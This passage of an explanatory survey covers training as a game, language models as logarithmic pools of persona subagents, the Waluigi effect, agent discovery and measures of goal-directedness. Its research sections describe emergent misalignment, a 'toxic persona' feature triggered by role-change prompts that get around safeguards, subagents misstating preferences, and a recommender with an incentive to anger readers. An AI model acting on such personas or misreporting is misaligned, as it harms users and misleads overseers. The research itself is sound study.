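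Schuurmans and Zinkevich (2016), in *Deep Learning Games*, turned the training problem into a game whose Nash equilibria correspond exactly to particular settings of the weights. For a network with one layer and a convex loss, the equilibria correspond to the weights with the lowest possible loss. For deeper networks without loops, whose units have smooth and convex response curves, the equilibria correspond one-to-one with the critical points of the training problem. An equilibrium of a deeper network may therefore not minimize the loss, because critical points include saddles like the one where both weights were 0.

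They also used the game to look for new training methods. One was *regret matching*, in which a player chooses each option in proportion to how much better it would have done by choosing that option in the past. Regret matching trained networks about as well as the usual methods and produced sparser models, with fewer connections in use.

Without convexity, even a local optimum may fail to be a Nash equilibrium. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* proves this for agents that share a reward and each control part of a joint policy. Gradient descent can stop where no small change helps, even if an agent could gain by making a large one. This could not happen in the theorem about teams of identical players, because a player's expected payoff was linear in its own probabilities, but a network's loss is seldom linear in a unit's weights.

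### Two networks with opposed losses

Some systems train several parts on different losses. In a *generative adversarial network*, introduced in 2014, one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Making the second network's task harder helps the first. Such a system may have no shared loss that training reduces.

Letcher and colleagues analyse these systems through the slopes of the losses. For each player, take the rate at which its loss changes as it changes its own choice. Then record how each of these rates depends on every player's choice. The result is a table of numbers called the game's *Jacobian*, J. Any such table is the sum of exactly one symmetric and one antisymmetric part:

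S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and A = ½(J − Jᵀ),

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. If A is zero everywhere, the game has an exact potential. This is the test that compares cross-derivatives, in another form. If S is zero everywhere, the game is what Letcher and colleagues call a *Hamiltonian game*, after the equations that describe a frictionless physical system.

The markets from the section on competing firms show how the parts combine. In the table below, a slash separates the two rows of each Jacobian, and a firm's loss is minus its profit. In the last row, one player chooses x with loss xy, and the other chooses y with loss −xy.

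| Game | J | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| springs with the same water | 2, 1 / 1, 2 | 2, 1 / 1, 2 | 0, 0 / 0, 0 |
| springs with different water | 2, 1 / ½, 2 | 2, ¾ / ¾, 2 | 0, ¼ / −¼, 0 |
| bags and imitations | 2, 1 / −1, 2 | 2, 0 / 0, 2 | 0, 1 / −1, 0 |
| losses xy and −xy | 0, 1 / −1, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 1 / −1, 0 |

The antisymmetric part turns the players around the equilibrium without bringing them closer to it. In the market for bags, the symmetric part also pulls both firms towards an output of 4, so they spiral in. That is why the market settles even though it has no potential. In the last game, nothing pulls the players in. If they adjust continuously, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so they keep circling the equilibrium at (0, 0) at a constant distance.

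Computers train networks in separate steps, which makes matters worse. With a step size of 0.1, the players move from (x, y) to (x − 0.1y, y + 0.1x). The square of their new distance from the equilibrium is

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²),

so each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 100 steps the players are 1.6 times as far away as they were at the start, and after 1,000 steps about 145 times. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. If the players take turns instead, the drift stops, but they go on circling.

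This comes from the way the players' incentives depend on each other, and opposed losses alone are not enough to cause it. If one player has the loss x² + y² and the other has −(x² + y²), their losses sum to zero, but neither player's choice affects what the other gains by changing. A is therefore zero, and x² − y² is an exact potential.

Letcher and colleagues propose a correction that uses only the antisymmetric part, A. Instead of following the usual list of slopes, ξ, the players follow ξ + λAᵀξ, where λ is a positive number. For the losses xy and −xy, the extra term moves the players straight towards the equilibrium. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step now reduces their distance from it by about 9%. In a potential game, A is zero, so the correction disappears.

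They tested the method on small adversarial networks. In one test, the generator had to reproduce data that formed 16 clusters in a plane. Ordinary simultaneous gradient descent failed, while the corrected version converged quickly. In another, the data had 75 dimensions, and the generator had to learn how widely the data spread in different directions. An ordinary adversarial network learned only one of the numbers that describe this spread, while the corrected version learned approximate values for all of them. The correction works because one designer controls both networks. A player minimizing only its own loss would have no reason to add the extra term.

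Adding the squares of all the slopes gives a single objective for such a game. This sum is zero wherever every player's slope is zero, and positive everywhere else. It resembles the function F that was 1 at every equilibrium and 0 elsewhere, except that one can write it down without first finding the equilibria. However, the sum doesn't distinguish good points from bad ones. If both players have the loss −(x² + y²), for example, they do better the further they are from (0, 0), but the sum is lowest at (0, 0), where both do worst.

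The lack of a shared objective also leaves engineers without a measure of progress. In ordinary training, a falling loss means the network is improving on its training data. Letcher and colleagues note that in an adversarial network neither player's loss is a useful guide to image quality, because each depends on how good the opponent has become.

### After training ends

When training ends, the weights stop changing, and the game in which the units chose them is over. The units may still be playing the other game, in which they choose how active to be, but their energies in that game depend on their inputs and fixed connections and don't include the training loss. In an adversarial network, the generator's loss during training depends on whether it fools its opponent. After training, people usually discard the opponent and keep the generator, which then only turns random numbers into images.

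Balduzzi shows that if a rectifier network uses gradient descent with a constant step size and no limits on the weights, one can calculate each unit's final weights from its starting weights and the record of play. In effect, the final weights are the starting weights plus all the corrections the unit received. The loss determined those corrections, but the unit need not represent the loss.

Suppose a network has two inputs, a number and the answer its trainers want, and the two are always equal during training. Training could produce a network that copies the number and ignores the second input, or one that copies the desired answer. Both have a loss of zero, so no unit in either network could do better by changing its weights, and we can't tell from the equilibrium among the units which network we have. If the trainers later ask for 7 when the number is 3, the first network outputs 3 and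 the second outputs 7. Only the second behaves as if it were still trying to give the trainers what they want, though it has only learned to copy a different input.

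## A language model as a pool of smaller agents

One can also divide a trained language model into parts according to what each would write, rather than into units. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then draws one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats any such probability distribution as an agent that favours the outcomes it makes likely. The agent's utility from an outcome o is log P(o), where P(o) is the probability of o. The idea comes from active inference, a theory in neuroscience in which an agent predicts the outcomes it wants to bring about.

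A subagent might be a persona that the model learned from its training text, such as a patient teacher or a villain in a novel. The whole model, like each subagent, is a distribution, so the whole and its parts are the same kind of object, as Kulveit wanted.

### From logits to a pool

A language model gives each word a score, called a *logit*, before it computes probabilities. A step called *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing the results by their total, so that they sum to one. Logarithms of probabilities can serve as logits, because softmax turns them back into the same probabilities.

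Suppose two subagents, A and B, choose among three outcomes, and the model averages their logits. For the second outcome, the average of log 0.09 and log 0.01 is log 0.03. Softmax exponentiates the three averages to get 0.9, 0.03 and 0.03, then divides each by their sum, 0.96, to give the last row of the table.

| Distribution | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
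| B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| linear pool | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |

The *linear pool* averages the probabilities themselves. The *logarithmic pool* multiplies them, with a weight βᵢ for each subagent as the exponent:

P(o) = (1/Z) Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ.

The weights sum to one, and Z normalizes the probabilities so that they do too. Any subagent with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it zero probability, because the logarithmic pool then gives it zero probability as well.

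To connect this with real networks, Lee and colleagues point to methods that split a network's parameters into simpler components, and they assume that the components' contributions to the logits add up. This is an idealisation because, although the last layer of a language model roughly adds up what earlier layers pass to it, the earlier layers also change what the later ones contribute. The scale of the combined logits is also a choice. If the model added A's and B's logits instead of averaging them, the first outcome would have a probability of 0.998.

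The pool has a single objective. Among all distributions P, it is the one that maximises

Σᵢ βᵢ E_P[log Pᵢ] + H(P),

where E_P is the average when outcomes come from P, and H(P) is the *entropy* of P, which is higher the more evenly P spreads its probability. The first term is a weighted sum of utilities like the one in Harsanyi's theorem. On its own it would make the model choose the first outcome every time.

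### When every subagent gains

Lee and colleagues ask whether a subagent does better in the pool than alone. They define its *welfare gap* as

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

Both terms use the subagent's own utility, log Pᵢ. In the first, outcomes come from the pool, and in the second they come from the subagent itself. Acting alone, A expects

0.9 log 0.9 + 0.09 log 0.09 + 0.01 log 0.01 ≈ −0.358.

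In the logarithmic pool it expects about −0.318, so it gains 0.040. B's numbers are the same with the last two outcomes swapped, so B gains the same amount. The two disagree about the second and third outcomes, and multiplying their probabilities makes both less likely, which leaves more probability for the outcome they both favour.

The linear pool lowers each subagent's expected score to about −0.445. It amounts to picking a subagent at random and letting it choose, much like the random ballot that Ngo favoured for settling values. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off. This is because averaging different distributions always produces a distribution with more entropy than the originals have on average, which makes the weighted average of the welfare gaps negative.

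With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling fails as well. If subagent i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the welfare gap is

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log[xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)].

A subagent gains only if the pool makes its favourite outcome more likely than the subagent does. The pool's probability x always lies between the subagents' own probabilities. If those are 0.9 and 0.6, an equally weighted pool gives about 0.79, so the subagent at 0.6 gains 0.08 and the one at 0.9 loses 0.25. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, both subagents lose.

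Lee and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, there are groups of every size whose members all gain, whatever the weights, as long as no subagent has all the weight. Like A and B, every subagent in their construction is almost certain of one shared outcome and gives a small probability to an outcome of its own.

In other groups, no choice of positive weights lets every subagent gain. Suppose three subagents each give 0.98 to a different outcome and 0.01 to each of the other two. A subagent gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome more than 0.98, and this can be true for at most one of them.

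### Splitting and copying

If we replace a subagent with smaller ones that pool to give the original, and divide its weight among them in the proportions used in that pool, the whole distribution stays the same. If the smaller ones are exact copies, each has the original's welfare gap, so a unanimous group stays unanimous.

A subagent can benefit from joining a group even when the different parts it can be split into lose. For example, A is the equal-weight pool of two distributions that are roughly (0.497, 0.497, 0.006) and (0.979, 0.010, 0.011). A gains from joining B, but the first part's expected score falls from −0.72 to −0.84 and the second's from −0.11 to −0.31. Lee and colleagues prove that such a split exists for any member of a unanimous group. Whether everyone benefits therefore depends on how finely the subagents are divided.

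Splitting a distribution into near-copies of itself does not produce a unanimous group, meaning one in which every part gains. When the parts differ only slightly from the whole, their gains and losses cancel to a first approximation, so if any part gains at that level, another loses. But if a distribution does have parts that all gain, every distribution close enough to it also has such parts.

### What the gain measures

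A positive welfare gap gives a subagent a reason to join the pool. This condition for willing membership differs from a Nash equilibrium, in which no subagent could do better by changing what it contributes.

Suppose A can misstate its distribution. If it reports (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the pool assigns the first outcome a probability of about 0.96, and A's expected score, measured by its true utility, rises from −0.318 to −0.267. A more extreme report would raise the score further, so A has no best response. This kind of exaggeration led Ngo to ask for incentive-compatible procedures in coalitions. The idea of joining is also hard to apply inside a network, where a subagent has never acted alone and can't leave.

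A subagent can also gain without a partner. Squaring A's probabilities and rescaling them gives about (0.990, 0.010, 0.0001), which raises A's expected score to −0.129, a much larger gain than B provides. Lee and colleagues use this kind of sharpening in one of their proofs. It raises the expected score for any distribution that isn't uniform, because log-score utility is highest when the favourite outcome is certain.

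In the example, sharpening accounts for the whole gain. A loses 0.088 from evening out the second and third outcomes and gains 0.128 from raising the first from 0.9 to 0.9375.

If subagent A's payoff were only its expected log-score, A would always choose the first outcome and score −0.105. But A gives the other outcomes a tenth of the probability, so something else must make it spread its choices. The natural candidate is the entropy term already in the pool's objective. If we add entropy to A's payoff, A's own distribution is worth exactly 0 to it and every other distribution is worth less. The pool's distribution, for example, is worth −0.041 to A.

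So the same pool makes both subagents better off by 0.040 if their payoff is the log-score, and worse off by 0.041 if it is the payoff that would explain their behaviour. Under the second payoff, no subagent gains from a pool that differs from its own distribution, and the logarithmic pool is the compromise with the smallest weighted loss. The second payoff seems the more coherent choice, but using it means giving up the unanimous benefit that the theory was meant to find.

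### Many sets of parts for one whole

Lee and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the model's output can't work out its subagents from that output alone. Any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be produced by pooling any number of different subagents, with any weights, provided that at least two of the weights are positive. One can even fix some of the subagents in advance and choose others to fit.

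When two subagents have equal weights, one can be any subagent Q, as long as the other is proportional to P²/Q. For example, the pool of A and B can be split into a fanatic, Q = (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), and a partner of about (0.9989, 0.0011, 0.00001). Together they produce exactly the same output as A and B, so an observer could describe the same model as two mild subagents or as a fanatic restrained by an opponent.

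Requiring both subagents to gain from the pool would rule out the fanatic but still leave infinitely many pairs. Subagents proportional to (30, k, 1/k) and (30, 1/k, k) have this pool for every positive k. A and B are the case k = 3, and both subagents also gain when k is 2 or 4.

Watching the model in more situations isn't enough to settle the question, because the recipe works separately for each prompt. Settling it requires a further condition, such as that the parts be simple or that they correspond to something inside the network that researchers can change.

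### A helpful persona and its opposite

Nardo described the *Waluigi effect* in 2023. After developers train a model to be helpful, it can become easier to elicit the opposite behaviour, for instance through role-play. The effect is named after a Nintendo villain who is the counterpart of the hero Luigi. Lee and colleagues offer an explanation that assumes a fixed set of personas and changes only their weights.

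Suppose a model made up of three personas is equally likely to give a polite or a rude answer. Luigi is polite with probability 0.9, Waluigi with probability 0.1 and a neutral persona with probability 0.5. Their weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.3 and the model's behaviour stays the same, Waluigi's weight must also rise to 0.3 and the neutral persona's must fall to 0.4.

In the general theorem, a persona opposes Luigi if its log-probabilities have a negative covariance with Luigi's when outcomes come from the model. Let cᵢ be the covariance for persona i, and let s² be the variance of Luigi's own log-probabilities. If Luigi's weight rises by δ while the model's log-probabilities change by at most ε (as a root mean square), then, leaving out smaller terms,

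Σ (weight opponents gain) × |cᵢ| + Σ (weight allies lose) × cᵢ ≥ δs² − εs.

When ε is less than δs, the right-hand side is positive, so either some opponent gains weight or some ally loses it. Lee and colleagues also conclude that if Waluigi is the only opponent and none of the others loses weight, Waluigi must gain. But this case can't arise, because the weights sum to one, so if Luigi gains and none of the others loses, Waluigi has to lose.

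The theorem depends on the limit on how far the model may change. Developers often impose such a limit to preserve what the model already knows, but they train the model in order to change its behaviour. If they took Luigi's extra weight from Waluigi, the model would be polite about 61% of the time. Where Waluigi does gain weight, the model is no ruder than before, because Luigi's gain offsets it. Explaining why rudeness becomes easier to elicit also requires assuming that a prompt can shift the weights.

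In a second theorem, Lee and colleagues prove that first bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi does, for the same small change to the model. The proof treats each persona as a direction in which training can move the model. One direction lowers bad outcomes fastest, and the largest possible reduction is proportional to how much of that direction the available personas cover. If they cover 0.6 of its length without Waluigi, and Waluigi adds a perpendicular 0.3, the total rises to √(0.6² + 0.3²), or about 0.67.

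The result assumes that Waluigi's direction was missing before, and it doesn't account for the drawbacks of bringing Waluigi out. The advantage comes from adding a direction, whichever character supplies it. The new part enters as a square, so its sign doesn't matter, and a new direction that made bad outcomes *less* likely would help just as much.

Lee and colleagues did not test either theorem on a model. They describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline and the persona names as heuristic, and they don't claim that the components correspond to circuits or personas in a particular network.

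### Looking inside trained networks

Other researchers have looked for such components directly. They often use a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They can then *steer* the model by strengthening or weakening one feature while the model runs. This gives evidence that an output distribution can't provide.

Much of this work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies the feature that most effectively steers a model towards such behaviour. In the training data, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds strongly to prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards by changing the character it plays. The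 paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature because it seems to represent a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal rates. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

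In their models, harmful training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened those for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. That looks like weight moving from one persona to another rather than Luigi and Waluigi both gaining weight. It doesn't refute the theorem, which is about strengthening a good persona while the model's behaviour hardly changes.

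These experiments are good evidence that networks contain separable components that influence behaviour across many subjects, but weaker evidence that those components have competing goals. A feature can make a model sound like a villain without having a payoff, and neither study measured whether a component would gain or lose by changing its influence.

Some evidence also counts against giving each persona one fixed weight. In a logarithmic pool, doubling a persona's weight doubles its effect on the log-odds between any two answers, whatever the subject. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) examines how persona effects change between stages of training. Training could make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to one particular attribute. Separate scaling factors for each combination of attribute and task predicted the answers to 45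 new questions better than one shared factor, although the strength of the evidence varied between models. In several pairs of models, one term for the attribute and one for the task accounted for most of the improvement. So if personas have weights, the weights seem to depend on the task as well.

In *Latent Agents*, Yi, Mueller and Lee (2026) trained single models to carry out internally a debate that would otherwise take several models. They found separate "agent subspaces" in the network's activity and could steer them one at a time. This shows that one network can hold several distinguishable debaters when it is trained to.

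The training method can also affect what researchers find. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used seven training methods to plant quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 54 small models. How well interpretability tools worked depended strongly on the method, so the researchers doubted whether models with planted traits are good stand-ins for ordinary ones.

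In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo raises a more basic problem with describing a mind by its outputs. He compares it to defining a parliament as something that produces laws at random, when the interesting part is how the members disagree, bargain and compromise. The logarithmic pool has the same limitation, because it combines the subagents in a single step and leaves out any process by which one might persuade another.

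Some models carry out part of such a process in writing. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) studies models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and finds that this reasoning contains debates between perspectives with different personalities and expertise. When researchers rewarded base models only for correct answers, conversational behaviour increased. Models trained first on conversations improved faster than models trained first on monologues. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), the same team reports that directly amplifying the conversation showed that it was one cause of the models' greater accuracy on hard problems.

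These voices take turns, but every word still comes from one distribution over the whole vocabulary. They also differ from Luigi and Waluigi because they all contributed to one answer during training, and the reward depended only on whether that answer was correct. If we treat the voices as players, they share a payoff, like the two taxis, even when they argue.

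## Testing from outside whether a group acts as one agent

A group's behaviour may show whether it acts like a single agent, even though a model's output doesn't reveal which subagents produced it. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require looking inside the group. The tester changes the group's circumstances in many ways and records what it does each time. The group counts as one agent if the results are predicted by a simpler model in which a single chooser pursues a single goal.

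### Rules that respond to change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

One example of an agent is a mouse on ice, with a square on either side of it. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way, so if it heads right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse heads left once it has learned of the change. It also heads left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice now makes it slip 75% of the time.

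A *causal game* is a diagram of such a situation, with arrows from causes to effects and separate symbols for choices, chance events and payoffs. Ordinary causal models assume that the rules governing different parts of a system are independent, but *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) points out that this assumption fails when there are agents. For example, the mouse's rule for choosing a direction depends on the ice and the cheese. The timing of a change therefore matters, because the mouse can adapt only to changes it learns about before it settles on a rule.

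*Causal abstraction* compares a detailed model with a simpler one. It requires a way to translate outcomes, such as turning a thousand votes into one national decision, and a way to translate changes, such as turning a thousand tax bills into one change in a country's goal. We can then make a change in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the change first and apply it to the simple model. The abstraction is valid if both methods always give the same result, including when nothing is changed. If outcomes are random, both methods must give the same probabilities.

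To pass the test, a group must have a valid abstraction that replaces it with one chooser that always does what is best for some goal. The chooser must also be a non-trivial agent, meaning that its rule changes with at least some circumstances.

A group can share a goal and still fail the test. The stag hunters can settle on hares even if both receive the party's score, which a single agent maximising that score would never do. Jørgensen and colleagues show with a similar game that such a pair fails if each player makes a best response, but passes if each expects the other to adapt to his choice, because both then go after the stag. Kenton and colleagues' own procedure for finding agents groups decisions by the payoff they serve, so it would count the hunters as one agent either way. They regard this as a mistake that future versions should correct.

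### An actor and a critic

In *actor-critic* learning, one part of a system (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor maximises the predicted reward and the critic minimises its prediction error, so neither is maximising the actual reward.

Suppose a website uses such a system to choose posts, and the reward is a click. Angry readers click with probability 0.9 and calm ones with probability 0.1.

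| Posts | Chance that the reader gets angry | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| measured | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| inflammatory | 0.7 | 0.66 |

An accurate critic predicts a reward of 0.26 for measured posts and 0.66 for inflammatory ones, so the actor shows inflammatory posts. If readers change so that calm readers click with probability 0.9 and angry readers with probability 0.1, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to measured posts. A single agent that wanted clicks would have made the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities, because an accurate prediction equals the expected reward. The actor and critic can therefore validly be described as one agent that maximises the actual reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested this description but did not give a general account of when it is justified.

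The proof assumes that the critic predicts clicks accurately for both kinds of post, including the kind the actor doesn't show. If the critic learns only from the posts readers see, nothing corrects its predictions about the posts they don't see. It might predict 0.26 clicks for each measured post and 0 for each inflammatory one. The actor would then show only measured posts, and neither part could do better by changing alone. But the pair would get 0.26 clicks per post instead of 0.66. Like the hunters who trap hares, the pair would be in equilibrium without maximising anything consistent with both descriptions.

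How we describe a system affects what we expect it to influence. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if it would care how its decision affected that variable, supposing that effect could be separated from all the others. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the payoff.

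The actor's path runs from the post to the predicted clicks, bypassing the reader's mood. The critic's path runs from the prediction to the prediction error. Someone who checked each part separately could conclude that the system has no incentive to make readers angry. When the system is described as one agent, the path runs from the post through the reader's mood to the click, so the system does have that incentive. Kenton and colleagues trace the puzzle to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had questioned whether such diagrams were reliable. The website example is a smaller version of the moderation bots case.

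### When the parts never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group isn't a non-trivial agent if each part that contributes to its choice follows a rule that stays the same whatever changes elsewhere. In that case, the group's rule can't change either.

The result also assumes that every change possible in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the simple model does not merge different inputs to the group's choice. For example, suppose a guard always admits people with red passes and turns away people with blue ones. If the simple model merges the two colors and records only whether someone has a pass, a shift from mostly red to mostly blue passes makes him look stricter, although his rule hasn't changed.

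A fixed rule can respond to its inputs, as a thermostat does to the temperature. But if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater. Similarly, they say that the process of training a network adapts to its environment, while the finished network usually doesn't, because its weights no longer change.

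Language models are harder to classify. If a prompt tells a model that two buttons have been swapped, the model may press the other button without any change to its weights. The model is following the same rule as before if we count the prompt as an input, but its rule has changed if we leave the prompt out of the description. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables one includes.

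### Five countries and three voting rules

To try out their test, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world's. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The interventions reduce each citizen's a by up to 0.1, as a tax or a campaign might, from a starting value between 0.35 and 0.65.

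They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utilities, and the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility. Payments make it best for citizens to report honestly. Under median voting, the country chooses the median of the levels that citizens want. Under the random-dictator rule, the country picks one citizen at random and adopts the level that citizen wants.

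For example, suppose a country has three citizens who don't care about world pollution and whose utilities are 2q − q², 4q − q² and 9q − q². They want pollution levels of 1, 2 and 4.5. The table shows what happens when the citizen who wants the most pollution pays a tax of 1 per unit.

| Voting rule | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 2.5 | about 2.33 |
| median | 2 | 2 |
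| random dictator | 1, 2 or 4.5 | 1, 2 or 4 |

In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Its best response then satisfies

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

Only the ratios A/B and D/B matter. Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that the interventions change A/B but not D/B. For the first two rules, they estimated D/B from how each country reacted when only other countries' citizens received an intervention. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to work out each country's A/B from the changes to its citizens. The next table gives the average error on 500 new sets, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the same pollution as before the interventions.

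| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, a country acts exactly as one agent of the assumed kind, because the sum of its citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility. The remaining error of 0.062 therefore comes from imperfect training of the neural network. A country that uses median voting may not fit the one-agent model exactly, because a different citizen may become the median voter when other countries pollute more. The model still removed 89% of the baseline error under median voting.

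With random dictators, the model did worse than a baseline that ignores the interventions. This doesn't show that the countries have no goals, because in each draw a country maximises the utility of one citizen, and that utility has the assumed form. But the goal changes with every draw, while the fitted model makes a single prediction for each set of interventions. The baseline error is almost four times as high as under the other rules, so most of it probably comes from not knowing which citizen will be drawn.

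The exact test compares probabilities, so a model of each country as an agent with a randomly drawn goal might pass it. The failure does show that one fixed goal per country, fitted in this way, didn't help predict the outcome. A mind that settled its values by Ngo's random ballot could be hard to predict for the same reason.

### Why behaviour leaves goals open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximising. A delivery robot that always takes the shortest route may receive a reward for arriving early or a penalty for every step, and an observer can't tell which from its route. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this ambiguity in 2000, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out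 exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the usual assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour.

They also determined how far real behaviour can depart from these assumptions before the inferred reward is wrong. For example, an observer who saw the sophisticated film-goer choose the worst film, and assumed that her preferences never change, would wrongly conclude that she likes it best.

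An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in new circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that maximises recoveries and knows exactly how well two treatments, A and B, work for its present patients. The system then has to treat patients who also take a pill that gives everyone normal blood pressure. The table shows two sets of beliefs the system might hold.

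| Treatment | Recoveries without the pill | With the pill, on one set of beliefs | With the pill, on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both sets of beliefs fit everything the system has seen, and both lead it to choose B for its present patients. With the pill, one set leads to B and the other to A, so nobody can tell from its past choices which it will prescribe.

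Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule a decision out. In this example, the observer adds the share of all patients who have normal blood pressure and recover on B to the share who have normal blood pressure and don't recover on A. If the sum is above 1, the system must prefer B. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It couldn't have exceeded 0.8, because only 40% of patients have normal blood pressure without the pill. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new circumstances were already common.

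### Interventions that tell goals apart

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better one can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues a given goal, more or less competently, than by assuming it acts at random. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

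The score depends on which goals one considers. Any system without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore tell us little. In one of their simulations, an agent received a reward for reaching any square in a large area. It always went to the nearest ones, so a goal of reaching only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the real reward did. If the agent could replan, blocking the nearest squares would show which goal it had, because it would go on to the others only if its goal was to reach any square in the area. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that future work use interventions to distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit.

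One useful test is to remove the reason for a step and see whether the agent still takes it. If a mouse no longer has to be in a particular place to get the cheese, and it stops caring where it is, it wanted the position only as a means. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using small mazes and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

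In another maze, two routes were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71% compared with 76%). Reflecting or rotating mazes made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply reacting to their layout. Something other than the stated goal was influencing the model, but it could have been a habit of treating keys as useful, so the experiment doesn't show that there is a second agent inside the model.

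Poor performance is weaker evidence of a competing goal, because the system may lack the necessary skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by first testing the skills separately. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (best result with those skills − random result).

Suppose a model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest possible tower. If random blocks give 15 cm, its measuring skill should allow 18 cm and it builds 17 cm, it scores ⅔ because it gained 2 of the possible 3 cm. Most of the models tested this way in early 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. A common reason was that the models measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. That could be mistaken for a conflict between goals, although a lack of persistence would explain it.

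An observer can separate the goals of the parts from the goal of the whole by changing the circumstances while holding one part fixed. Suppose the website's readers start clicking more when they are calm, but its engineers have stopped the critic from learning. The critic's predictions stay at 0.26 and 0.66, so the actor keeps showing inflammatory posts. If the critic can still learn, its predictions change and the actor stops showing those posts. The actor alone therefore pursues predicted clicks, and only the actor and critic together pursue real ones.

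If the parts learn from separate rewards, one can also change each part's reward in turn, as with the taxes on the springs and the bags. If two parts affect each other in opposite directions, as the two kinds of bag do, then the parts have no potential, whatever units their rewards are measured in.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measurement can be objective, and that examining a system's mechanisms doesn't settle where to draw the boundaries either. Kenton and colleagues' point about the choice of variables supports part of this. But once an observer has fixed the variables and the possible goals, an intervention can still show that one of those goals is a poor predictor of the system's behavior.

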